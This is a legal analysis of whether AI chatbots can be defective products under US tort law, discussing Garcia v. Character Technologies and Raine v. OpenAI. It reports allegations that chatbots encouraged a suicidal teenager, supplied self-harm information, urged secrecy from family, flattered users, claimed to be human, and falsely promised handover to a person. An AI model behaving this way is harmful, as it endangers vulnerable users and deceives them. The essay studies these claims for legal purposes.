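# Product liability claims against AI chatbots and the consumer expectations test

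## How the law decides whether a product is defective

American tort law lets people seek compensation for injuries, and product liability is the branch that covers harm from the goods companies make and sell. Since 2024, injured users and bereaved families have brought such claims against the makers of AI chatbots, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Google. They argue that a chatbot is a product and that its makers designed it badly. Most of the facts in these lawsuits are allegations that have not been tested at trial, but courts have begun to apply product liability rules to chatbots.

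Judges and scholars developed the rules on defective products for power tools, soda bottles and cars, long before chatbots existed. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general legal rules can handle new technology and that legislatures should rarely add special ones. The chatbot cases challenge that view somewhat, because they depend on what "product" and "defective" mean for a chatbot.

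### Liability without fault

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict product liability, a seller is liable for harm that a defective product causes, whether or not the seller was careless. The best-known statement of this rule is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They have no legal force of their own, but state courts often adopt parts of them.

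In *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, Cantú (1989) writes that the 1961 draft of Section 402A covered only food, the 1962 draft added cigarettes, soap and hair dye, and the final 1964 version covered all products. According to Cantú, only one decision at the time supported such a broad rule, a California case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user. Other courts adopted the rule after the American Law Institute did.

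The section applies to a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable for the resulting physical harm, provided the product reaches the user without substantial change. This is true even if the seller took all possible care, and even if the injured person never bought anything from the seller.

The Supreme Court of California explained how strict liability differs from negligence in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), still the state's basic opinion on defective design. The jury judges the maker's conduct in a negligence case and the product in a strict liability case. A company that took reasonable care can therefore defeat a negligence claim and still lose on strict liability if the jury decides with hindsight that the design was unsafe. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective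 and that the defect caused the injury.

Lawyers sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a unit that departs from the maker's design, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit made to that design shares it. The court in *Barker* gave the example of an earthmoving machine without rear-view mirrors. A failure to warn is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk the maker knew or should have known about. The court's example was a telescope with poor instructions for attaching its sun filter.

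Design defects are the hardest for courts to assess. A jury can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing a defective bottle with properly made ones, but when the design itself is at fault, every unit has the same flaw, so courts need another standard.

### What an ordinary consumer expects

Under comment i, an official note to section 402A, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is dangerous "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer" with the knowledge common to the community. The drafters wanted to protect sellers of products whose risks everyone knows, such as sugar, butter and liquor. This standard grew into the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way.

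Comment i is a problem when people expect very little of a product, as Ray Barker's case showed. In 1970 he was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a construction site when the load appeared to tip. His coworkers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber hit him. The loader had no seat belts, no roll bar and no outriggers (extendable arms that steady some lifting machines). The trial judge told the jurors they could find a design defect only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the maker, ten to two.

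The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. It thought comment i treated consumer expectations as the most the law could require of a maker, when they should be the minimum. Consumers often don't know how safe a product could be, and the public's low expectations of a dangerous machine should not excuse its maker. So the court let injured people either prove that the design fails the consumer expectations test or rely on the risk-benefit test (other states call it the risk-utility test), under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. To weigh these, the jury considers how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

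The court also moved the burden of proof, which may matter more than the wording of either test. Under California's risk-benefit test, the injured person has to prove only that the design caused the injury. The maker must then persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the maker loses if the jurors cannot decide. The court put this burden on the maker because evidence about feasibility and cost is technical and the maker has most of it.

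In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer expectations test. A skidding Datsun had hit Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. The wheel broke loose and collapsed rearward, the floor crumpled, and she fractured both ankles. She blamed a weak weld, which would be a manufacturing defect, and the design of the frame and the bracket that held the wheel. The trial judge instructed the jury on both of California's tests for design defects, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

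General Motors asked the court to abolish the expectations test. It argued that the test cannot be defined, that it rests on the unstable and often unreasonable opinions of people who know little about engineering, and that it lets juries skip the weighing of risks and benefits that any design requires. The court refused, but it limited the test to cases in which users can tell from everyday experience that a design fell below minimum safety. In those cases the manufacturer may not defend the design with expert testimony on its merits, and neither side may ordinarily call experts to say what consumers expect. In all other cases the judge must instruct the jury on the risk-benefit test alone. Soule's case required the risk-benefit test, because no ordinary driver knows how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed. She still kept her award, because the parties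 had fought the trial almost entirely over expert evidence on risks and benefits, and the wrong instruction had probably not changed the outcome.

According to a footnote in the opinion, an expert may be allowed to testify about what users of a specialised product actually expect if those users know the product much better than jurors do.

### A car under both tests

One of the Supreme Court of California's examples is a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. This is an easy case because drivers expect cars not to do that. Once the injured driver proves that the design caused the explosion, the jury can find a defect without hearing from an engineer. The risk-benefit test would almost certainly lead to the same answer, but through a longer analysis.

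Soule's Camaro is a harder case because consumer expectations don't settle whether its design was defective. The answer depends on the engineering, so a jury has to hear both sides' arguments about it. Soule's experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame would have limited how far a loose wheel could travel. General Motors replied that the Mustang's design was not distinctly safer across all the collisions a car might be in, and that one newer Ford had adopted the Camaro's layout.

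A car sold without seat belts in the back arguably passes the consumer expectations test, because any buyer can see that the belts are missing and would not expect their protection. It would very likely fail the risk-benefit test, because belts are cheap and the injuries they prevent are severe. The California case *Luque v. McLean* (1972) involved a similarly obvious danger, an unguarded hole in a power lawn mower. The court still held that a jury could find the mower defective.

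A product can also fail the consumer expectations test when it might pass the risk-benefit test. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), which the court summarised in *Soule*, a woman became seriously ill with toxic shock syndrome, which her doctors concluded was caused by tampons. Few people then knew of the risk. The trial judge gave the jury only the consumer expectations test, and the appeal court approved, reasoning that the woman "had every right to expect" no such illness from a seemingly harmless product. The jury therefore did not have to weigh the maker's reasons for choosing its materials.

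A product's complexity does not by itself rule out the consumer expectations test, because people can have firm and reasonable expectations about what a device will do without knowing how it works. *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2002) concerned an air bag, which few drivers could explain. The California Court of Appeal still held that the trial judge was wrong to exclude the test as a matter of law.

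### The Restatement (Third) and Florida's refusal

The American Law Institute's 1998 volume on products liability, part of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, replaces section 402A and sets a separate standard for each of the three kinds of defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". Consumer expectations become one factor among several. The injured person has to prove that such an alternative existed, whereas in California the maker has to justify the design it chose.

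FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* reports that, under the drafters' comments, the alternative design must be practical, technologically feasible and safer overall, not merely safer in the accident that happened. The plaintiff does not need a prototype, and the design need not have been on sale if an expert can testify that the maker could reasonably have adopted it. A court may waive the alternative-design requirement for a product so dangerous and of so little value that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it.

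The Supreme Court of Florida rejected section 2(b) in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015). William Aubin had supervised a building site in the early 1970s and breathed dust from joint compounds and ceiling sprays that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. In 2008 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. A jury found for him, and the judgment against Union Carbide came to $6,624,150. An intermediate appeal court overturned the judgment, holding among other things that the Restatement (Third) governed the case and that Aubin had offered no alternative design. The Supreme Court of Florida reinstated the judgment and kept the consumer expectations test.

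The court's reasons apply to much more than asbestos. Makers shape what consumers expect through the image they give a product, so the court thought it fair to hold them to those expectations. It also objected that section 2(b) reintroduces negligence into strict liability and adds an element that a negligence plaintiff would not have to prove. Finally, it quoted the concern of Pennsylvania's highest court that this requirement could exempt "novel products with no alternative design".

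In practice, Florida does not use the consumer expectations test alone. The state's standard jury instructions listed it and the risk-utility test as alternative definitions of a design defect, and the Supreme Court of Florida left those instructions in place. A plaintiff may show that a safer design existed but does not have to, and the maker may argue that no safer design was possible or that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Lower courts have also found exceptions. Faegre Drinker (2020), a law firm, describes a later case in which an appeal court accepted a risk-utility instruction alone for a complex medical device.

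### Products, chatbots and the first ruling in a case

These tests apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and includes other items if their distribution and use are sufficiently analogous. The American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) quotes this definition in a note on a federal appeal in which the judges held that a piece of software was not a product under New Jersey law. That decision was unpublished, and both sides had agreed on the definition, so it is weak authority for software in general. Bexis (2023), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, reads both Restatements as confined to physical things. That reading fits section 402A, whose comments refer to "chattels",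 better than section 19, which can include analogous items.

The law on defective products fits chatbots awkwardly, partly because a chatbot has so many parts. Developers choose most of them, though nobody writes the individual replies in advance. They train the language model, the program that generates the replies, and influence how warm or agreeable those replies are through further training. They write the instructions that give the chatbot a persona, such as a brisk assistant or a devoted companion. They decide how much it remembers from one conversation to the next, which messages and replies the filters block, and whether anyone checks a user's age. They also decide whether the chatbot responds to a mention of suicide by giving a helpline number, ending the conversation, alerting a person or simply carrying on.

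*Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm McGuireWoods, lists what plaintiffs have challenged so far: emotionally immersive conversation, weak guardrails, and poor age checks or parental controls. The plaintiffs say that safer designs were feasible. The firm expects a dispute over whether a "safer" design would just be a less effective one, as General Motors argued about the Mustang. It also considers it an open question whether the replies a model generates are a product or a service.

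Chatbot makers usually raise such objections first in a motion to dismiss, which California state courts call a demurrer. The motion asks the judge to end the case early, and the judge decides it by assuming that the alleged facts are true. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, a teaching text, includes an Illinois example from 1995. A man said that a stray bullet from target practice in a gravel pit had ricocheted and made him fall from a truck. The court dismissed his strict liability claims without needing to find out who had fired the bullet, because even if his account was true, strict liability does not apply to firing guns. His negligence claim against the city was still pending.

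A judge ruling on such a motion may decide that a chatbot app can be a product, or that a complaint describes a design defect the law would recognise. The judge does not decide whether the app was in fact defective, what its users expected of it, or whether it caused anyone's death. If the motion fails, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and the maker can contest every allegation at trial. One trial judge's ruling on the law does not bind another judge with a similar case.

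## Garcia v. Character Technologies: when a chatbot app counts as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had been using Character A.I., an app on which people chat with AI characters, for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's makers in federal court that October. The case never reached trial, but in May 2025 the court ruled that a chatbot app can be a product, at least for some purposes.

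### The app and the lawsuit

Before founding Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were engineers at Google, where they worked on an early conversational language model called LaMDA. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched their company's app, Character A.I., on the web about a year later. Users could talk to ready-made characters, such as celebrities, fictional people and job interviewers, or create their own by entering a name and a description. The app was rated for children aged twelve and over until August 2024. That month, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired both founders.

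This account of Sewell comes from Garcia's allegations. He started using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were romantic or sexual, and some touched on suicide. Within a couple of months, Garcia says, he was addicted. He spent more time alone and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. Five days before Sewell died, his parents took away his phone. He found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters, and died soon afterwards.

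Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) named Character Technologies, its founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She brought strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, along with claims for negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. To show that the app is a product, she pleaded that it has a definite appearance and location once someone installs it, that every copy is the same, and that the company markets it to the general public. She also pleaded that the company could have made the design safer by limiting the app to adults, using the paid subscription as an age barrier, putting warnings in the app, offering parental controls and a way to report harmful chats, or removing the features that make the characters seem human.

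Garcia also pleaded that her claims arose from the company's own activities, not those of third parties. That would put the claims outside section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

Judge Conway ruled on the motions to dismiss in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, filed on 21 May. She assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must at this stage, and let almost all of the case proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request.

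### A service, an idea or a product

The defendants argued that strict product liability cannot apply to Character A.I. because it is a service. Garcia called this an "all or nothing" approach and replied that the app could have some aspects of a service and many aspects of a product.

The case was in federal court because the parties came from different states, but Florida law governed the product claims. Florida follows section 402A, which gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but does not define the term. Judge Conway therefore looked at the purpose of strict liability and at decisions from elsewhere, as Florida's highest court does when asked to apply the rule in a new setting. That court had used this method to extend strict liability to claims by injured bystanders and claims against companies that lease out goods.

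Some of those decisions favoured the defendants. Courts have long held that ideas are not products, and the best-known example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The federal appeals court for the western states held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The court feared that strict liability would deter authors and publishers from sharing ideas.

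The *Winter* court left room for exceptions. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, which the *Winter* court explained by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without reflecting on its ideas. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be similar. A chatbot doesn't fit either comparison neatly, because people read its replies as they would read a book, even though no author wrote them.

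Judge Conway relied on cases that apply the same rule to entertainment, though she did not cite *Winter* itself. Courts rejected strict liability in one case where a mother said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and in another where the plaintiff blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* materials. A third court, in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), distinguished the physical containers of ideas, which can be products, from the ideas they communicate.

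Garcia's best Florida authority was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). The plaintiff, who was hit by a Lyft driver, argued that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver and caused the crash. Lyft asked the trial court to rule that its app was not a product, but the court held that it was. It reasoned that the medium that delivers information is a product even though the information is not, and that the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it conveyed. Judge Conway also cited a recommendation from a case against the dating app Grindr that treated the app's lack of age detection as a design choice. Neither authority carries much weight, because *Brookes* is a trial court decision and the Grindr case ended before any judge adopted the recommendation.

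She concluded that Character A.I. is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Courts call on this content and design distinction to separate harm caused by ideas or expression from harm caused by how a digital product is built.

Judge Conway's examples of design were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms programmed into the characters, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The sexual nature of some conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide were content. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the case, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, therefore sounds broader than the ruling was. The limit to design defects applied only to the product claims. Judge Conway allowed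 the negligence claim separately, because by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

### When the harm comes through words

The distinction is easy to apply to *Brookes*, because a driver who is looking at a phone can crash whatever is on the screen. But Garcia alleges that months of conversation harmed Sewell, not the mere presence of an app on his phone.

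Judge Conway dealt with this in one sentence. Even if conversations with the characters were what ultimately harmed Sewell, she wrote, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning is too broad. The readers in *Winter* could equally have said that the bad advice reached them only because the publisher did not check its books, and they still lost. If any missing safeguard turns harmful words into a design defect, the rule that ideas are not products would bar few claims.

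A better test may be whether someone can describe the proposed safety feature without singling out an idea to suppress. Limiting the app to adults passes, since the limit does not depend on what any character says. Adding a button for reporting problems also passes, as does removing the animated dots that make a character appear to be typing. Content still matters indirectly to the age limit, because the reason to keep children out is what the characters might say to them.

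Age checks also raise a causation problem. Sewell was already old enough for the app's rating, so checking his age would have helped only if the company had also raised the minimum age or given teenagers a different version. Garcia did ask for an adults-only app, but a jury would have had to consider that restriction and the age checks together.

The other two examples of design are less clear. A setting that excludes indecent content is a feature of the app, much like a parental lock on a television, but it can work only by sorting words by their meaning. The mannerisms are even harder to classify. Garcia complained that characters stutter, make sounds like "Uhm" and often insist that they are real people. These are all words that the model produces, but Judge Conway treated them as design because the company programmed the mannerisms. She did not explain how to distinguish a mannerism from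 other things a character says. A tendency to declare love, or to stay in character when a user mentions suicide, could also come from the company's training and instructions.

Garcia's lawyers could have argued that the defect is the chatbot's tendency to say certain kinds of things, and that each conversation is only evidence of that tendency. This is probably the strongest answer to *Winter*, because a chatbot's maker, unlike an author who chooses each sentence in a book, chooses a system that will produce sentences of a certain kind. The defendants would have replied that such a tendency still concerns the content of speech. The ruling does not settle this question, which affects the most serious allegations in the case.

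### The tests for a defect

Judge Conway decided that the app could be a product, but she did not apply the consumer expectations test or mention the risk-benefit test. Her discussion of whether Garcia had properly stated each claim covers negligence, failure to warn and several others, but it has no separate analysis of what would make the design defective.

Garcia had pleaded material for both the consumer expectations test and the risk-benefit test. She alleged in her original complaint that the app was "not reasonably safe for ordinary consumers or minor customers" and that ordinary consumers would not have realised the risks. Her list of safer designs would have supported a risk-benefit argument. Florida's standard instructions let a jury consider either test, so both could have come up at trial. Nobody had to decide what a parent or a 14-year-old may reasonably expect from an app rated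 for 12-year-olds.

The defendants challenged the failure-to-warn claim by arguing that Garcia had not shown that she restricted her son Sewell's technology use or usually read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to plead such a history. She found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of its dangers.

### Google as the maker of a component

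Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character A.I. and was only an investor and a supplier of services. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product in a way that made that product defective.

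Judge Conway agreed with Google that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character A.I. was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have run without the specialised processors Google's cloud business provided. Judge Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a car seat maker had designed its seats with the car company but had not taken a substantial part in integrating them into the cars.

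In this part of the ruling, the alleged defect was the language model's humanlike character, which supposedly led Sewell to read too much meaning into its text. This alleged defect is closer to the content of the conversations than a missing age check is. It also shows why it matters whether "the app" includes the model.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Judge Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The law professor Eric Goldman criticised this reasoning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, pointing out that the court could not consider any evidence about corrective measures taken after Google decided in 2021 not to release its model. He is right, but this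 follows from the rules for a motion to dismiss, and Google could have presented such evidence later. A related weakness seems more serious, which is that concerns about LaMDA in 2021 do not show what Google knew about a different company's app in 2023 unless the two models were closely connected.

### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit, because the characters' output is speech and users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway accepted part of this argument, agreeing that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. Courts recognise the rights of listeners, and a company may assert its customers' rights, as a beer seller once did for young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer.

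Character Technologies still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Judge Conway thought it had not done so. The defendants compared the characters to those in video games, which the US Supreme Court has protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Judge Conway replied that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do the same. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett of the Supreme Court wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves the removal of hateful posts to an AI tool. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

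The judge declined to decide the question in the defendants' favour so early, but she could have reached a different view later. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project described the decision more strongly, listing the rejection of the First Amendment argument among the ruling's "important holdings" in their case summary.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, thought the ruling was wrong. Its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and argues that AI output deserves protection, as expression made with any other tool does. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, warned that a final ruling against protection would discourage generative AI development if other courts followed it.

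According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia replied that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's predictive text. Even if it did, she argued, it would not cover the kind of harmful output that led to her son's death.

FIRE's objection has some force, because Judge Conway had already accepted that listeners have rights of their own. If those rights do not depend on who is speaking, the lack of a human author may not matter much. But winning this point would not necessarily have ended the case for the defendants, because a claim about missing age checks or parental controls might survive even if every reply were protected speech.

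### The refused appeal and the settlement

In federal court, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss usually cannot appeal until the case ends. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable legal question if the answer might end the case much sooner. Character Technologies asked for this, and FIRE supported the request, arguing that higher courts should not have to wait years to rule on AI and speech. *Family* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Garcia's side conceded that the questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but said that answering them would do little to advance the case. Judge Conway refused to accept four outside briefs, according to *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025).

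On 15 July 2025, the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports two reasons for her decision: the case would continue even if the defendants won on appeal, and the appeal court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, not just a question of law.

By then the two sides had begun to gather evidence and were still fighting over whether the founders belonged in the case. Judge Conway had given Garcia 90 days to look for evidence that a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. In August Shazeer again asked to be dismissed, saying that he had no connection to Florida and that Character Technologies was a properly run, independent company. Garcia's lawyers answered that he had completely controlled the company. In September Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to read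 her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled similar cases at the same time. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

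Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed the May 2025 ruling (785 F. Supp. 3d 1157). Other judges may follow it but don't have to, and Florida's own courts remain free to read Florida law differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending to AI systems the approach they took to social media, though "confirmation" is a strong word for one trial judge's decision on untested facts. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) cited the ruling that April as an example of courts applying the ideas of product, defect and design choice to new technology.

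## Raine v. OpenAI: what an ordinary user may expect of a chatbot

Garcia settled without a decision on how safe users may expect a chatbot to be. Matthew and Maria Raine raised the same question when they sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April. They sued under California law, which lets an injured person prove a design defect by the consumer expectations test alone. Their allegations have not been tested at trial, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

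### What the Raines allege

According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar and the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. The Raines allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, encouraged him, and discouraged him from letting his family find out. By March he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT.

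The Raines object to several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Its memory, which OpenAI turned on by default, carried personal details from one conversation to the next. Its replies contained humanlike cues such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". The Raines also say that OpenAI built the model to flatter and agree with people, and they quote the company's admission that its replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had no hard stop for conversations about self-harm, although it would refuse a request for the full text of a copyrighted book.

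OpenAI also ran moderation software that scored each message for harmful content. The Raines say it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. Of these, 181 had a confidence score above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. Yet OpenAI did not end any conversation or alert his parents. The software was not perfect. By the Raines' own account, it gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero. The flags are better evidence of what OpenAI knew and could have done than of what users expected, because an ordinary user does not know that such scores exist.

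In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, the Raines added the more serious accusation that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm and that OpenAI deliberately removed this protection. They allege that five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it told the model to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Ostrovsky (2025) reports in TIME that, according to the family's lawyers, this changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

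The two complaints are not fully consistent. In August the Raines said OpenAI's rules still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests but undermined this by also requiring it to assume good intentions. In October they said OpenAI had removed the refusal rule, dating the removal to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, the rule ended before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly.

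### The expectation in the complaint

The Raines allege that GPT-4o fails both of California's tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, they allege that a reasonable consumer would not expect an AI chatbot to "cultivate a trusted confidant relationship with a minor" and then, when the minor is in crisis, to provide "detailed suicide and self-harm instructions and encouragement". They add in their amended complaint that a reasonable consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" during normal use.

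Hardly anyone would disagree with the original wording, but it is so specific that it assumes most of what the two sides dispute, including whether ChatGPT's replies amounted to encouragement. OpenAI could instead say, for example, that users expect a chatbot to urge a person in crisis to get help, which the company says ChatGPT did more than 100 times. A jury could accept both descriptions and would then have to decide whether urging someone to get help is enough if the chatbot then answers the dangerous question.

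The sentence about degrading safeguards draws on OpenAI's own statements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, on the day the Raines sued, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The Raines say OpenAI has since repeatedly attributed ChatGPT's safety failures to long conversations, in which its safeguards weaken. They also cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 alongside a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on questions about self-harm instructions when testers asked them one at a time, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns.

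Some of that drop may come from harder questions rather than longer conversations. Still, it is probably the Raines' best evidence of a gap between what users expect and what they get, because someone who sees ChatGPT respond carefully to a first question has no reason to think it will become less careful later. But the Raines also call the idea that safeguards degrade in long conversations a distraction. They mainly blame OpenAI's removal of the refusal rule, and they say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation and it did, its safeguards were badly designed from the start and did not degrade.

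### Whose expectations count

The Raines do not say whether their "reasonable consumer" is a teenager, a parent or an adult who uses ChatGPT at work. A teenager might enjoy the warmth of the replies and see no danger in it. A parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework aid might expect something closer to an encyclopedia, and would not usually see the conversations. Adults who have caught chatbots making things up may expect less of them. Adam was also a customer himself, having paid for a subscription from at least January 2025.

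The wording of the complaint avoids part of this problem because it mentions a minor as the person harmed, not as the person whose expectations matter. Adult jurors can therefore agree with it without imagining what a 16-year-old believes about chatbots. OpenAI might object that it cannot always tell who is a minor, but the Raines say ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age.

Most of the other families suing OpenAI would need different wording. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the ages of the five people who died in the first eight cases proposed for joint handling. Two were minors, and the others were 23, 26 and 48. The parents of the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, also rely on consumer expectations. According to a client alert by McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing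 the conversation over to a human but never connected him to one. This allegation may suit the test better than anything in Raine, because people of any age would expect such a message to be true, and a jury would not need an engineer to explain why.

Another question is whether people have used chatbots for long enough to have settled expectations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in November 2022. Three years later, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked to combine the California cases and stressed how quickly ChatGPT had spread. They wrote in their motion, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. They also cited Pew Research Center findings that the number of American adults using ChatGPT had doubled in about two years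 and that twice as many teenagers used it for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023.

These figures measure use, not trust. They show that ChatGPT is familiar, but someone who uses it for essays and recipes may never have thought about how it should respond to a suicidal teenager. That may not matter much, because the Supreme Court of California treats a car that explodes at a stoplight as an easy case for the consumer expectations test, even though few drivers have been in one.

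The jury might never see a survey of what people expect from a chatbot, because lawyers usually present surveys through experts, and under *Soule* neither side may ordinarily call experts to testify about what consumers expect. The exception for specialised products doesn't seem to help, because ChatGPT is a mass-market product that many jurors will have used. Jurors would then have to rely mainly on their own experience.

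### Whether a judge would let the jury decide

OpenAI can argue that *Soule* rules out the consumer expectations test here because everyday experience doesn't cover how a language model is trained. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, AI developers may similarly argue that the usual design-defect analysis doesn't work because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming.

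That argument is more of a problem for the risk-benefit test than for the consumer expectations test. Few drivers can explain how an air bag works either, yet a California appeal court refused to rule out the expectations test in an air bag case. The test depends on whether users can recognise the failure, and the Raines describe one that anyone reading the chatbot's messages would recognise. They would still have to prove that the design caused Adam's death, which may well require experts.

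The stronger objection is that the remedy the Raines want, which is for ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide automatically, may not always be safer. A person in crisis might take a refusal as another rejection, or might go elsewhere. The Raines cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a helpline. Jurors would want to hear from clinicians about whether it should then end the conversation, but under the consumer expectations test, OpenAI could not call them to defend its design.

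A judge might therefore treat the allegations differently from one another. The claim that ChatGPT gave a child in crisis dangerous information seems within ordinary experience. The claims about memory, agreeableness and safeguards that weaken over time are harder to judge without knowing what the alternatives would cost, so a judge would probably send them to the jury under the risk-benefit test alone. The choice of test may also matter less than it appears to, since the Raines plead both, and Terri Soule kept her award even though her jury should not have been given the consumer expectations test.

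### Misuse and foreseeable use

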